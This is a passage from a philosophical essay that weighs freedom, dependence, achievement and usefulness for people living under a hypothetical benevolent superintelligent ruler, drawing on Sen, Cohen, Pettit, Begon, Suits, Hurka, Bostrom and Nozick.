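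Richard Arneson's view would allow that decision. The encyclopedia associates him with a perfectionist reading of Sen's phrase about what people "have reason to value". On this reading, a person has reason to value something because it is valuable, whether or not she agrees. If music is valuable in this way, B has a reason to play that he is ignoring. But this brings back the perfectionist's complaint about B, which the capabilities approach had avoided, and the problem of showing that the perfectionist's scores are right. A defender of Sen can reply that the idle population chose its life knowingly, which no one can say of A.

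That reply depends on people continuing to choose, so it makes one functioning, the use of practical reason, more than optional. B can leave the cello in its case for a year and still choose to play it later. But if he lets the ruler make all his decisions, including whether to continue the arrangement, his last use of practical reason is to give it up. He may still have the capability for a while, but as long as the arrangement lasts, he isn't choosing his ease in the way Sen says the religious man chooses his hunger.

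## Whether being looked after is enough without control

B's ease may still do him good even if he no longer chooses it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Sen's approach leaves too little room for such benefits. In *Equality of What?* (1993), he complained that Sen's idea of capability has an "athletic" character, as if people fared well only through their own efforts. He thought this overestimates how much freedom and activity contribute to well-being. If Cohen is right, people whom a ruler keeps fed, healthy and safe need not be worse off because they played no part in it.

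### Babies, nutrient drips and places without malaria

Cohen agreed with Sen that we can't measure how well people are doing by the goods they have. He also agreed that utility is no better a measure, because people with expensive tastes may need far more than others to be equally satisfied. Cohen used the word *midfare* for the states that goods produce in a person and that in turn affect her satisfaction. For example, a loaf of bread is a good, being nourished by it is midfare, and the satisfaction of having eaten it is utility.

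Midfare includes capabilities and the functionings that people achieve by using them, and Cohen argues that it also includes benefits people receive without doing anything. Food nourishes babies and keeps them healthy without their exercising any capability, and their contentment isn't the only reason to feed them. A nutrient drip can nourish an adult in the same way. Someone who lives where there is no malaria stays free of the disease without doing anything about mosquitoes. Cohen associated Sen's neglect of such benefits with the Marxist idea that people fulfil their potential through activity, rather than finding their highest good in passive consumption.

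This is the strongest argument that A need not be worse off, because it doesn't depend on hedonism. A's health is good for her just as D's is for D, whoever is responsible for it. Cohen could accept Nussbaum's comparison of such care to looking after infants, and reply that the infants are still well nourished.

But the argument works only for benefits that someone else can provide. A drip can nourish a patient while she lies still, but to play a sonata she has to act herself. Cohen values freedom and counts it as part of midfare, so he can agree that A lacks options that C has. He gives good reason to believe that the ruler's care benefits A, but it doesn't follow that A has every benefit worth having.

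### Sen's reply and the farmer who wants rain

Sen answered in 1993 that he had never intended any athleticism, and that words such as "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. Pettit (2001) recounts in *Capability and Freedom*, a defence of Sen, that Sen had already argued a decade earlier that people can be free without exercising control themselves. When the police prevent street crime, they serve the liberty of someone who doesn't want to be mugged, even though she has done nothing to prevent it. Doctors may also withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because she would have refused it, even if they think it would improve her chances of recovery. Things then go as she would have chosen, although she makes no choice at the time.

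Sen later used the term *effective freedom* for cases where things go as a person would have chosen, whether or not she makes that happen. By this standard, living without malaria is a freedom for anyone who would choose it, so Sen doesn't need a separate category for passive benefits to count it.

In *Amartya Sen's Unequal World*, Cohen (1994) argued that Sen stretched the word "freedom" too far by applying it where people merely happen to get what they want. When a person exercises freedom successfully, Cohen argued, it is valuable both that the world is as she wants it and that she has made it so. He granted that her having made it so sometimes matters little. But a farmer who wants rain and gets it is lucky, and has no freedom over the weather.

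If nearly everything in A's life under the ruler goes as she would have chosen, Sen's broad notion of freedom seems to make her one of the freest people who ever lived. This is odd, because the ruler may never have considered what she wants.

### Getting what you want because you want it

Pettit keeps Sen's idea that freedom doesn't require active choice, but he adds conditions that exclude luck. A person is free in some matter only if her preference is *decisive*, meaning that she gets what she prefers because she prefers it. The unconscious patient meets this condition, since the doctors would have treated her if she had wanted treatment. The farmer doesn't, because the rain would have fallen anyway.

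A person's preferences can decide what happens even if she gives no instructions. Pettit describes a kind of *virtual* control, in which a person leaves an arrangement alone only because it gives her what she wants, and would have it changed if it stopped doing so. A woman who never tells her gardener what to plant has this kind of control if she would speak up as soon as he dug out the roses.

Pettit holds that someone choosing between two options is free only if she can get either one and her preference decides which. If it were enough to get the option she actually prefers, people could free themselves just by changing what they want, and a prisoner who came to love his cell would be free.

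Pettit also requires that the preference not depend on anyone's favour. He imagines an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He opens generous food centres, hires excellent foreign teachers, subsidizes helicopters for public travel, and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. His subjects are free to accept or refuse any of this. They have excellent prospects of being healthy and educated, but Pettit denies that they have the capability, because the potentate could stop at any time.

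Pettit supports this condition by adapting the argument about the prisoner. Suppose a subject keeps annoying her master, who interferes with her plans in return. If depending on his favour didn't matter, she could make herself free by learning to flatter him, which Pettit finds absurd. In a variation on the potentate's case, people get their benefits by fawning on him, his family and his favourites. Pettit thinks they give up their standing as persons in return for comfort.

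Pettit considers dependence on favour a stronger argument for capability than the value of being able to refuse a benefit. Arneson and other critics can say that the freedom to starve is a luxury, and not worth having if more people go hungry as a result. They would find it harder to say that the potentate's subjects have nothing to complain about. Pettit adds that people who can't refuse a benefit usually also depend on favour for it, because anyone with the power to stop them from refusing it presumably also has the power to take it away.

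This argument is harder to defend for a superintelligent ruler than for the potentate. The potentate is troubling largely because he might change his mind, or because his subjects have to grovel to prevent it. A ruler whose care was permanent and unaffected by flattery would cause neither problem. The argument would then depend on the claim that living at another's mercy is bad even if that mercy never ends. Pettit accepts this claim, since he says the subjects lack capability "however probable" it is that the potentate will continue to look after them. His complaint therefore differs from the case for keeping up skills as insurance, which weakens as the ruler becomes more reliable.

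Pettit traces the claim to the republican tradition, in which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere at will in her choices, even if he never uses it. Hobbes and Bentham held instead that only interference takes away freedom. According to Pettit, this let reformers like Bentham regard women and servants as free so long as their masters were kind, without demanding an upheaval in marriage or employment law. Most readers today will side with the republicans about wives and servants. But if a reader objects mainly because a kind husband in 1800 could turn cruel, that objection doesn't apply to a ruler that can't turn cruel.

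People who accept the republican view still have to decide how much freedom is worth. Pettit suggests that in normal circumstances it may be wrong to give up any capability for better prospects, although he allows that starving people might do better to fawn. On that view, if people were already reasonably well off, no improvement in health could justify handing power to the ruler. That is a very strong claim, and the potentate's case shows only that dependence is bad, not that it always outweighs the benefits. A parent might reasonably accept dependence if only the ruler could cure their child's illness.

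### Separating what is good for people from what a government should do

In a 2005 article, the philosopher Serena Olsaretti defended Sen without requiring control. As Begon (2015) explains in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, Olsaretti argues that valuable functionings make people's lives go well only if people endorse them. People are most likely to endorse what they have freely chosen, and they choose more freely when they are also able to go without. A government should therefore give people options, even though it cares about how well their lives actually go.

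Begon objects that Olsaretti sets too low a standard for endorsement. Olsaretti requires only that nobody forces the functioning on a person, so even someone under hypnosis might count as endorsing it. Begon adds that options become unnecessary if a government finds a better way to secure endorsement. Olsaretti replies that we don't know enough to identify the cases in which force would eventually make people endorse what is good for them. This reply is sensible for human governments, but a superintelligent ruler might know enough. It could then take away people's options consistently with Olsaretti's argument, as long as they came to endorse the results.

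Begon's reply concedes much more to Cohen. She agrees with him that people can benefit from things they had no part in achieving, and that freedom requires control. Cohen thought this left Sen's followers two bad options, either saying that only active people fare well or calling mere good luck "freedom". Begon thinks they can avoid both, because a theory of what governments should provide doesn't have to be a complete theory of what is good for people. A government that eradicates malaria without consulting anyone may improve everyone's health and still treat them wrongly, by acting as if their judgement didn't matter.

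Begon adopts Pettit's conditions and adds two of her own. People must form their preferences without coercion, with knowledge of the relevant facts, and after careful thought. They should also have a say in which options exist, not only in which ones they take. She illustrates this with a ruler who sets up schools and hospitals, then hands them over to an independent body that he can't influence. On her reading of Pettit, the ruler's subjects are free because he can no longer take the services away. Begon thinks they still lack an important freedom because they had no control over how the system was set up.

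No individual can control everything that affects a whole population. If one person could decide whether a region had malaria, nobody else would have any control over it. Begon therefore wants groups to make such decisions democratically, with everyone's preferences counting equally. She also limits what a majority may decide. In her example of a serious but rarely fatal disease, a vote to make a vaccine compulsory seems permissible if the vaccine has no side effects, but probably not if it would leave half the people who take it infertile.

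Begon admits that each voter still has very little influence over the result, but she replies that the point of collective control is respect, not getting one's way. A citizen who loses a vote has still had her preference counted, whereas a government that consults no one insults even the people who would have agreed with it. This explains why people might object to a ruler that makes excellent decisions. But Begon doesn't try to persuade anyone unmoved by the value of autonomy, and a welfarist can accept everything she says about passive benefits and still support such a ruler.

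### Volunteers, servants and machines

Sen and Begon disagree about a disabled woman who needs help to leave her house. Suppose she can go out whenever she likes, either because kind volunteers always come when she calls or because she has servants who must obey her. Begon reports that Sen, in a 2001 reply, held that she has the same capability in both cases. Begon grants that the volunteers may well make her freer, but denies that this is the kind of freedom a government should aim to secure. The volunteers could lose interest, and the woman may have to stay on good terms with them to keep their help. To avoid ethical doubts about employing servants, Begon suggests replacing them with machines.

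Cohen would count the woman's outings as benefits whoever helps her, since he thinks it doesn't matter how a person gets an advantage. Olsaretti's argument doesn't distinguish the cases either, because nobody forces the woman to go out. Under Pettit's conditions, she is free when the servants help her but not when the volunteers do. If machines help her, whether she is free depends on who else can switch them off.

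| What helps her go out | Can the helper or anyone else withdraw the help at will? | Has the capability, for Sen | Free, by Pettit's conditions | Secure enough to be a policy aim, for Begon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Servants who must obey | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines that only she controls | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines that the ruler can switch off | Yes | Yes | No | No |

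The last row adds a case to Begon's example, and its verdicts follow from what each author says about the other cases. It shows that replacing people with machines doesn't make anyone independent. The ruler is a machine, but it is more like a volunteer than a servant because nobody can order it to come.

The number of helpers also matters. If one volunteer comes on nine days out of ten, the woman is stuck at home about 36 days a year. With three such volunteers who act independently, she is stuck only when all three fail to come, which happens on average one day in a thousand, or about once every three years. She also has less reason to flatter any of them, since she can call someone else. Pettit allows that independence from favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will, so three volunteers leave her freer than one. The ruler could be more reliable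 than any number of volunteers, but if it withdrew its help, she would have nobody else to call.

### Three questions to ask about the ruler

People can have more or less control under a benevolent ruler. How much they have depends on whether the ruler acts on their preferences or on its own view of their good, whether it would act differently if their preferences were different, and whether they can take away its power. The table gives invented names to three rulers that differ in these ways.

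| Ruler (invented) | What it acts on | If people's preferences change | Can people withdraw its power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Its own view of their good | Carries on as before | No |
| Host | What they prefer | Changes course | No |
| Steward | What they prefer | Changes course | Yes |

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people in a valley want their river left alone, and the guardian also judges that this is best for them. Under any of the three rulers, the river keeps flowing and the people are equally satisfied. If the 900 later decide they want a dam and a lake, the host and the steward build the dam, while the guardian leaves the river as it is. People who have always agreed with their ruler therefore can't tell from their satisfaction whether it acts on their wishes.

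Under the guardian, the people of the valley are like the farmer who gets his rain. Under the host, they are like the potentate's subjects, or the citizens of Mill's milder despot, who have their liberty only as long as he allows it. Only the steward meets all of Pettit's conditions. For Begon, it would also matter whether the people had a say in setting up the arrangement and whether they think for themselves about it. A steward that quietly taught everyone to want what it planned to do would follow their preferences perfectly but fail her conditions.

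It would be hard to keep a steward from turning into a host. Pettit describes three pressures that make democratic governments respect people's preferences even when most citizens do nothing. Officials fear a public backlash, activists press the claims of people like themselves, and rules can ensure that those who govern also suffer when the governed do. None of these would work easily on a superintelligent ruler. It would have little to fear from angry citizens or activists, and since it doesn't eat, fall ill or grow old, bad food and bad hospitals would do it no harm. People would need some other way to remove it, and they would have to be able to manage without it. If everyone lived like A, dismissing the ruler would mean going hungry, so people could hardly use their right to do it.

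Control also has to last beyond the generation that sets up the arrangement. A population might knowingly vote for a permanent ruler, but its grandchildren would have had no vote. Begon accepts that every generation limits the options of later ones, since nobody can consult people who don't yet exist. But she thinks we should try not to leave later generations without any control in a whole area of life, and a permanent guardian or host would take away their control in every area it governed.

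### Why control does not settle the question of idleness

Cohen's examples concern welfare, where the case against the guardian is weak. A person under the guardian is as healthy and well fed as she would be under the steward. A welfarist can object to the guardian only if its rule makes people unhappy or denies them something they want, such as having a say.

Pettit and Begon's complaint about freedom applies equally to A, B and C, who all live under the same ruler. If that ruler is a guardian, C's thirty hours a week of demanding activity give C no more control over public affairs than A has. So the complaint can't explain why anyone would think C's life better than A's. D's usefulness doesn't guarantee control either, since a surgeon may operate on grateful patients every day under a dictator who never consults her.

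Suppose A lives under the steward. Every ten years she and her neighbours look into the alternatives and vote to keep it. In between she swims, eats well and sees her friends. On Begon's account she has to use some practical reason to think over her vote, and the community needs enough people with practical skills to make dismissal a real option. But this doesn't require much from A herself. She can leave farming and medicine to others, and she never needs to develop a talent for music or mathematics.

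Pettit's conditions require even less of her. Her preferences would be decisive if the steward found out what she wanted and did it, as long as nobody could override her. A rich heir with obedient servants and a secure income already lives much like this. He gets what he wants because he wants it, and he depends on nobody's favour. He may also never have done anything difficult. Since he has plenty of control, anyone who thinks he has wasted his abilities needs a reason other than a lack of it.

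## Whether a skill is worth having when nobody needs it

C plays music for thirty hours a week, with as much skill as D brings to surgery, so C has not wasted any abilities. A reader may still think that D has the better life, because patients need D's operations and nobody needs C's music.

To judge need by itself, we have to remove the other differences between C and D. Suppose that they have an equal say in public affairs, and that the ruler could do what C does equally well but no better. They still differ in what would happen if they stopped. If D stops operating, some patients stay ill, but if C stops playing, the ruler can play the same music in the hall that evening.

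### Suits and the grasshopper who would not work

In Aesop's fable, an ant works all summer while a grasshopper plays, and the grasshopper has no food when winter comes. Bernard Suits takes the grasshopper's side in his philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978). Its hero would rather die than stop playing, and defends his choice by explaining what a game is.

Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* sets out his full definition, which has three parts. Players have a goal that makes sense apart from the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, so a golfer can't carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. And the players accept the rules because doing so makes the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford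 a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine. He would be playing a game if someone gave him one and he happily left it in the barn.

Outside games, people have no patience with rules that add needless obstacles. In an example from *Philosophizing About Games* (Broadview Press), Smith wants to take the quickest route from A to C, through B, but learns that he may not. He asks whether there are dragons at B, and there are none. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits as calling it "decidedly irrational" to add such obstacles in anything but a game.

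Suits then imagines a utopia in which machines supply every good on demand and nobody has emotional troubles. He argues that most of the activities people value would disappear. Moral effort needs wrongs to put right, science needs unanswered questions, and art, he thinks, needs human hopes and disappointments to portray. Games survive because players set their own obstacles. Since people in utopia do everything for its own sake, Suits concludes that playing games is the ideal of existence.

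The argument does not establish that games are the supreme good. Some of the best activities may be possible only when something is wrong, in which case games would be only the best of what remained in utopia. Hurka, who wrote the first half of *Games and the Good*, also rejects that claim, though he thinks games are one good among many.

Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia*, argue that Suits contradicts himself by putting games in utopia, because games need inefficiency and he defines inefficiency in a way that rules it out there. If being inefficient means wasting something scarce, a golfer with endless time and energy isn't inefficient when he uses clubs. But walking to the hole with the ball would still be easier and more certain than hitting it there, and that seems to be enough to make golf a game.

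In a 2018 post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about automation, finds a different tension in Suits's view. On one reading, Suits thinks this society will arrive whatever we do, and that we are just lucky it will be ideal. But Suits also suggests that people should start designing games now to prevent boredom later. If the games are needed to prevent boredom, they are useful, and so are the people who invent them.

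Suits himself ends with a doubt about whether people could be content with only playing games. One of his utopians builds houses by carpentry, though he could have them by telepathic order, because carpentry takes more skill. The Grasshopper foresees that people like this will come to think life isn't worth living if they are only playing. They will persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that long-solved scientific problems still need solving, until they forget that these were ever games. The Grasshopper also recounts a dream in which he convinces people one by one that whatever they do is really a game, and each person vanishes once convinced. Research Outreach describes a tension in the book between the ant's ideology of work and the Grasshopper's.

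This is a prediction about what people want, and it may well be right. It suggests that C could be unhappy in a way that more games wouldn't cure. But if C wants to be useful, a false belief in being useful doesn't satisfy that desire, just as a user of Nozick's experience machine doesn't actually write a novel.

### Why difficulty might be good in itself

An essay in the New Statesman (2019) argues that success at a serious game is an achievement, which is why we admire great players and why people spend years learning to play well and take pride in it. Fun is the obvious reason to play, but the essay points out that it doesn't explain the admiration, the years of learning or the pride.

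Hurka gives two arguments that difficult activities are good as such. One starts from ordinary judgements about achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement unless one has a disability, and building up a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. These cases differ largely in how hard they are. The other draws on Nozick's experience machine, which Hurka takes to suggest that it is good to be connected to reality through knowledge and achievement.

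Hurka prefers goals that form a hierarchy, and he uses a simple model to quantify this preference. Each goal a person reaches, other than by luck, counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal that served as a means to it. Suppose someone reaches one main goal through two intermediate goals, each of which required two smaller ones. The main goal is worth 7 units, the intermediate goals 3 each, and the four smallest 1 each, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated successes are worth only 7. If the person fails at the last step, the 7 units for the main goal are lost and the total is 10, so on this model success counts as well as effort. The more goals depend on one another, the more places there are to fail, which is one reason the most valuable achievements are also difficult.

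Climbing a mountain may have great value even though standing on top of it has none, because only the form of the aims counts. Hurka contrasts this with Aristotle's view that when an activity aims at a product, the product is better than the activity. He finds the opposite, modern view in Nietzsche and in Marx's hope that people will still want to work after scarcity ends.

Hurka adds that if difficulty is good, it is also good to love difficulty for its own sake. An amateur golfer who accepts the rules because they make the game hard has both goods, while a professional who plays only for money has only the first. So C may have an advantage over D, who may operate only because the patients are ill and the job pays the rent. But D could also love the difficulty of surgery, as many surgeons presumably do.

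Tasioulas, who wrote the second half of *Games and the Good*, disagrees, holding that the primary good in games is play rather than achievement, though *Games and the Good Life* points out that both philosophers count both as goods. If Tasioulas is right, B can get much of what is good in games from an easy hand of cards with friends, and C's long hours of practice matter less.

Bradford (2016), summarizing her book *Achievement* in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. An acorn that grows into an oak achieves nothing, and neither does someone who reaches the summit of Everest by helicopter. The competence requirement excludes people who succeed without understanding what they are doing. It also excludes lottery winners, who bring about something very unlikely without exercising any skill (Philosophical Disquisitions,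 2017, on Bradford's book). Luck can still play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin.

Bradford explains the value of achievement by adding the will to the capacities that perfectionists usually prize. On this account, achievement is valuable because doing something difficult exercises the will and doing it competently exercises reason. A critic can point to a virtuoso violinist who plays a very difficult piece effortlessly. Bradford can reply that the piece is difficult for violinists in general, but if the value lies in exercising the will, other violinists' effort doesn't seem to add anything to this performance. Dunkle's *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* avoids the problem by measuring difficulty by how hard other people would have to work to compete.

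### A problem the ruler could solve at once

Suppose C takes up mathematics and spends ten years proving a conjecture using two theorems and four lemmas. The ruler could have printed a proof in a second. In D's world, another mathematician proves the same conjecture by the same steps, and nobody could have given her the proof.

Hurka's model gives both mathematicians 17 units. If C had asked the ruler for the proof, C would have the result without the steps, which might be worth 1 unit or nothing. Bradford's theory leads to the same conclusion, because both did something difficult and knew what they were doing. The ruler's ability to solve the problem doesn't make it easier for C, just as printed answers don't make a crossword easier for someone who doesn't look at them.

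C's difficulty is real, though a critic might call it fake because C could end it at any time. C invented the rule against asking the ruler, but that rule only leaves the conjecture as hard as it already was. If C decided to write the proof left-handed in the dark, C would be creating the difficulty, and difficulty of that kind adds little to Hurka's total.

On Bradford's theory, C might even do better than the other mathematician, because resisting the temptation to ask takes extra willpower. That seems wrong, because someone who works for ten years beside a sealed envelope containing the answer may have remarkable self-control but hasn't produced a greater piece of mathematics. Bradford could reply that only effort that goes into the proof counts, which would make C and the other mathematician equal again.

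Choosing to keep an obstacle does change the risk. A climber who can call for rescue at any moment faces the same rock as one who can't, but needs less courage. In his Astral Codex Ten review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander likes the book's brief suggestion of zones where the machines can't save anyone, but asks what should happen when a climber dying in a crevasse shouts that she regrets her choice. If the machines rescue her, the danger wasn't real, but if they don't, someone has let her die for a hobby.

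Bradford also considers washing clothes with a basin and a washboard, which is hard work and therefore, on her theory, an achievement. She says people shouldn't bother, because they have obligations to meet and more valuable achievements to pursue, such as careers and families. But she notes that people already bake bread and brew beer when better bread and beer are easy to buy. Under the ruler, most of these obligations disappear, so C has a stronger reason than D to spend the day on something difficult, although C still has better choices than laundry.

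So the difficulty depends little on whether anyone needs the result. But the mathematician in D's world gives everyone a proof that nobody had, while C gives them one they could have had by asking.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Matthew Hammerton's review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* explains the book's distinction between two ways people could become redundant. In *shallow redundancy*, machines have taken over the jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope with that in a good culture of leisure, which would educate them for hobbies, friendship, art, sport and conversation. In *deep redundancy*, all effort has become unnecessary, even the effort people put into improving themselves. There is no point in exercising if tiny robots can condition the body during sleep, or in studying if a machine can write knowledge and skills directly into the brain.

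If only jobs have gone, C still has to practise in order to play well, so the practice has a purpose. Under deep redundancy, C could go to bed with a skill of 1 and wake up with 8, so even practice becomes an obstacle that C chooses to keep. Parents face the same problem. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a machine could be a perfect substitute parent, so that people might slightly harm their children by looking after them personally.

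Bostrom answers the problem of purpose with what he calls five rings of defence. People could still have pleasure, rich and varied experience, and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also have *artificial purpose*, which comes from goals they adopt to have something to aim at, as a climber adopts Everest, or that machines design for them. The last ring is *sociocultural entanglement*, where a result depends on who produces it. Cuthbertson gives the examples of caring for someone one loves and making a gift by hand. Similarly, a father who wants a drawing from his four-year-old daughter can't get it from a machine, even if the machine draws better than she does.

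Alexander, one of the reviewers, thinks artificial purpose becomes "gimmicky" when it has to supply a real effect on other people. In his example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so the climb really does spare someone sadness. He also wonders whether sport would survive perfect knowledge. If a computer could tell a weightlifter from his genes and training exactly what he would lift in two years, the contest might lose its interest. That would remove the suspense, but lifting the weight would be as hard as before, so Hurka's and Bradford's reasons for valuing difficulty would still apply.

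The economist Robin Hanson objects, in a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom imagines future people with the tastes of present-day academics in rich Western societies. People from other civilizations might care more about honour or having countless descendants. The criticism is fair, but it bears more on which artificial purposes people would choose than on whether choosing one is enough.

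Hammerton's complaint is more relevant to the choice between C and D. Bostrom suggests that intense and beautiful experiences could make up for a deficit in meaning, but he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other, so a reader can't tell whether the trade is worth making.

### Danaher and the achievement gap

Danaher welcomes the end of work more than most critics of automation do. In his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that many jobs are bad for the people who do them and that we should be glad to lose them. But he worries that as machines also take over science, medicine and the solution of moral problems, what people do may stop affecting what happens in the world. He compares two responses. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with machines to stay useful, and in a "virtual utopia", they give up trying to be useful and devote themselves to games and other pursuits with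 low stakes. Danaher prefers the virtual utopia, so he would have some reason to prefer C's life to D's.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation creates gaps where a good result is no person's achievement. They describe this as the inverse of a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to be to blame. If a surgeon watches while a robot operates, the patient recovers just as well, but the surgeon can take little credit.

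A gap in one area doesn't mean fewer achievements overall. A surgeon whose robot handles routine operations may have time to attempt harder ones. In D's world, automation could increase what people achieve at work as long as machines leave some useful tasks undone. Under the ruler no such tasks remain, so the gap covers everything useful. C still achieves plenty, but nothing the world would have lacked without C.

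### Contribution as a separate good

Hurka accepts that this is a real loss. Suppose two activities are equally complex and difficult, but one frees a nation from oppression and the other wins a chess tournament. Hurka thinks the first activity's better consequences also make it better as an activity. He borrows Parfit's example of someone who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of him, his work was better than it would have been had the city been destroyed, even if he died without knowing. In the same way, people in utopia could take every step that doctors take today, but if pushing a button would have cured the patients, they would miss the value of actually curing people.

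Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life sets a similar standard. According to Hammerton, Bostrom concedes that life in deep utopia would lack one thing it requires, an orientation towards the good that actually produces value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good things that exist. Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) gives him some support. Wolf holds that a life is meaningful when someone loves things worthy of love and engages with them positively. She doubts that copying out *War and Peace* by hand would qualify, however much a person enjoyed it. C's music seems to qualify, because Bach is worth playing well whether or not anyone needs to hear it.

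Paid work today combines several of these goods. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), name four: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. C can achieve excellence, belong to a community of fellow musicians and be recognized by an audience without a job. Social contribution is harder to replace because it depends on what other people lack.

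People may also stop turning to one another. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* argues that the greatest effects of AI will come from tools that serve human interests too well and so weaken people's dependence on each other. This can happen without anyone intending it. People who ask a machine for advice get better or quicker answers, so they make fewer calls to the friends who used to advise them.

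### Difficulty, effect and mattering to others

"Nobody needs it" can therefore mean that a skill has lost its difficulty, its effect on the world, or its importance to other people. C and D compare differently on each.

| Possible loss | Does D have the good? | Does C have it? | Could C restore it by choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Yes | Yes | C already does, by choosing hard tasks |
| Effect on the world | Yes | Very little | Only if others agree to do without the ruler's help |
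| Mattering to others | Usually | Perhaps | Only if others care that it is C who does it |

D's effect on the world is smaller than it looks. If D operates on 200 patients a year, and colleagues would treat 170 of them if D left, then D makes a difference to only 30. Many people today are easier to replace than a surgeon. A shop assistant whose employer could replace her within days has very little effect of this kind, though she serves hundreds of customers. Anyone who prefers D to C because D makes a difference should therefore think that millions of working people already share most of C's loss.

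C can still do things for people, but those things would get done anyway. If C bakes bread and the neighbours eat it, C has fed them, although the ruler would have fed them otherwise. C can take up a difficult hobby alone, but can be indispensable only if other people cooperate. The neighbours would have to give up the ruler's bread. A village could agree to this, and its baker would then matter in much the way D does. But the villagers would have to accept a worse breakfast whenever the baker fell ill, and any of them could change their minds.

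A person can matter to others even when nobody is in need. The members of C's quartet may want to play with C in particular, even if a machine would play the part equally well. In this respect C may be better off than a surgeon whose patients never learn her name. But C also depends on the other players' choices. If each of the other three prefers human company on seven evenings in ten, and they decide independently, all three will turn up on only about one evening in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). C's loss depends on how many people choose the machine, and C's own willingness to play affects that only slightly.

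D's life has two fewer points of satisfaction than C's. If their difficult activity is about equally valuable, anyone who prefers D's life must think that having an effect and mattering are together worth more than those two points. If C's friends still want C's company, having an effect must be worth that much by itself. This preference is uncomfortable because D has an effect only while patients are ill. G. E. Moore similarly noted that compassion for real pain may be better than compassion for imaginary pain, but the best possible world couldn't contain it. Hurka makes the same point about utopia, which may lack the good of useful work and still be better on balance.

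Suppose D could press a button that would cure every patient and leave surgeons with nothing to do. If D refused in order to stay useful, we would doubt that D had ever cared much about the patients. A good surgeon would press it and might miss the work for years, as parents may miss being needed by children they raised to be independent.

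## Whether a skill is worth less when a machine is better at it

In the comparison of C with D, the ruler could do what C does only as well as C. A superintelligent ruler would be far better. Suppose the ruler improves on Monday night, and C plays the same sonata on Tuesday as on Monday, to the same friends and with the same enjoyment. Nobody needed C's music on either day. If C's skill is worth less on Tuesday, its value must depend on how C ranks against the ruler.

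### Four standards of excellence

Calling someone an excellent chess player can mean that she meets a fixed standard, that she has come close to her own potential, that she is better than most people, or that she is better than most players, human or machine. Suppose someone switches on a machine that beats all 1,000 chess players in a region. One of those players, C, can solve 80 of the 100 problems in a difficult book, could solve 90 after the best available training, and ranks 50th among the 1,000.

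| Standard (invented figures) | C before the machine | C after the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed standard | 80 of 100 problems | 80 of 100 problems |
| C's own potential | 80 of a possible 90, or 89% | 80 of a possible 90, or 89% |
| Other humans | 50th of 1,000 | 50th of 1,000 |
| Every agent | 50th of 1,000 | 51st of 1,001 |

Only C's rank among all agents falls, and that rank is an odd thing to care about. If someone ran 10,000 copies of the machine, C would drop to 10,050th place even though no one was playing better than before.

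The machine can affect the other three standards indirectly. If it is a good teacher, it might raise C's potential from 90 problems to 95, so C's 80 would be only 84% of that potential. C's rivals might study with it and overtake C, or people might start using a harder book. A machine that nobody consulted would still outrank C, but it would have none of these effects.

Most perfectionist arguments need only standards that don't change when a machine becomes better at a skill. Hurka and Gilabert judge people by their own beliefs, aims and capacities, which a ruler's grander aims do not diminish. Aristotle notes that Olympic crowns go to competitors even if a spectator is stronger, and this would still hold if the spectator were a machine.

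Two views more readily imply that a skill is worth less when a machine is better at it. Dunkle measures the difficulty of an achievement by how hard others would have to work to compete. If the others include the ruler, which would hardly have to work at all, C's best game is no more of an achievement than tying a shoelace. On the extreme view associated with Nietzsche, only the greatest lives count, so if the ruler has a life of its own, that life might be the only one that counts. Defenders of either view can avoid these results by comparing humans only with humans, but they then need a reason to limit the comparison to one species, a limit Dorsey finds arbitrary.

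A skill is less useful when someone or something else is better at it, since patients, for example, want the best surgeon they can get. This may be why being surpassed seems so serious today, when it can put people out of work.

### Nozick's jump shots

C may play as well as ever and still struggle to be proud of it. Nozick discusses this discouragement in *Equality, Envy, Exploitation, Etc*, chapter 8 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A man in an isolated mountain village can make 15 basketball jump shots in 150 tries, while each of his neighbours makes one. Everyone thinks he is very good until the professional player Jerry West arrives. In Nozick's other example, a mathematician who occasionally proves a nice theorem discovers a group of "whizzes" who settle each of his conjectures as soon as he thinks of it.

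Nozick expects both men to conclude that they were never very good. He argues that people judge how well they do something by comparing themselves with what others do or could do, so there is no independent standard. He quotes Leon Trotsky's prediction that under communism the average person will rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx, and replies that such a person would have problems of self-esteem.

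The villager still makes one shot in ten, however, and his opinion of himself is the only thing West has changed. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) also quotes the philosopher Andrew Mason's objection that if comparison were the only way to tell whether people had done their best, we couldn't distinguish someone who had developed his talents further than others from someone who was simply born with more. Nozick points out that consoling an untalented person by telling him he has fulfilled more of his potential than most people have is another comparison. But the consolation doesn't need the words "than most people". A pianist who can play a piece that defeated her last year has improved, whatever anyone else did in the meantime.

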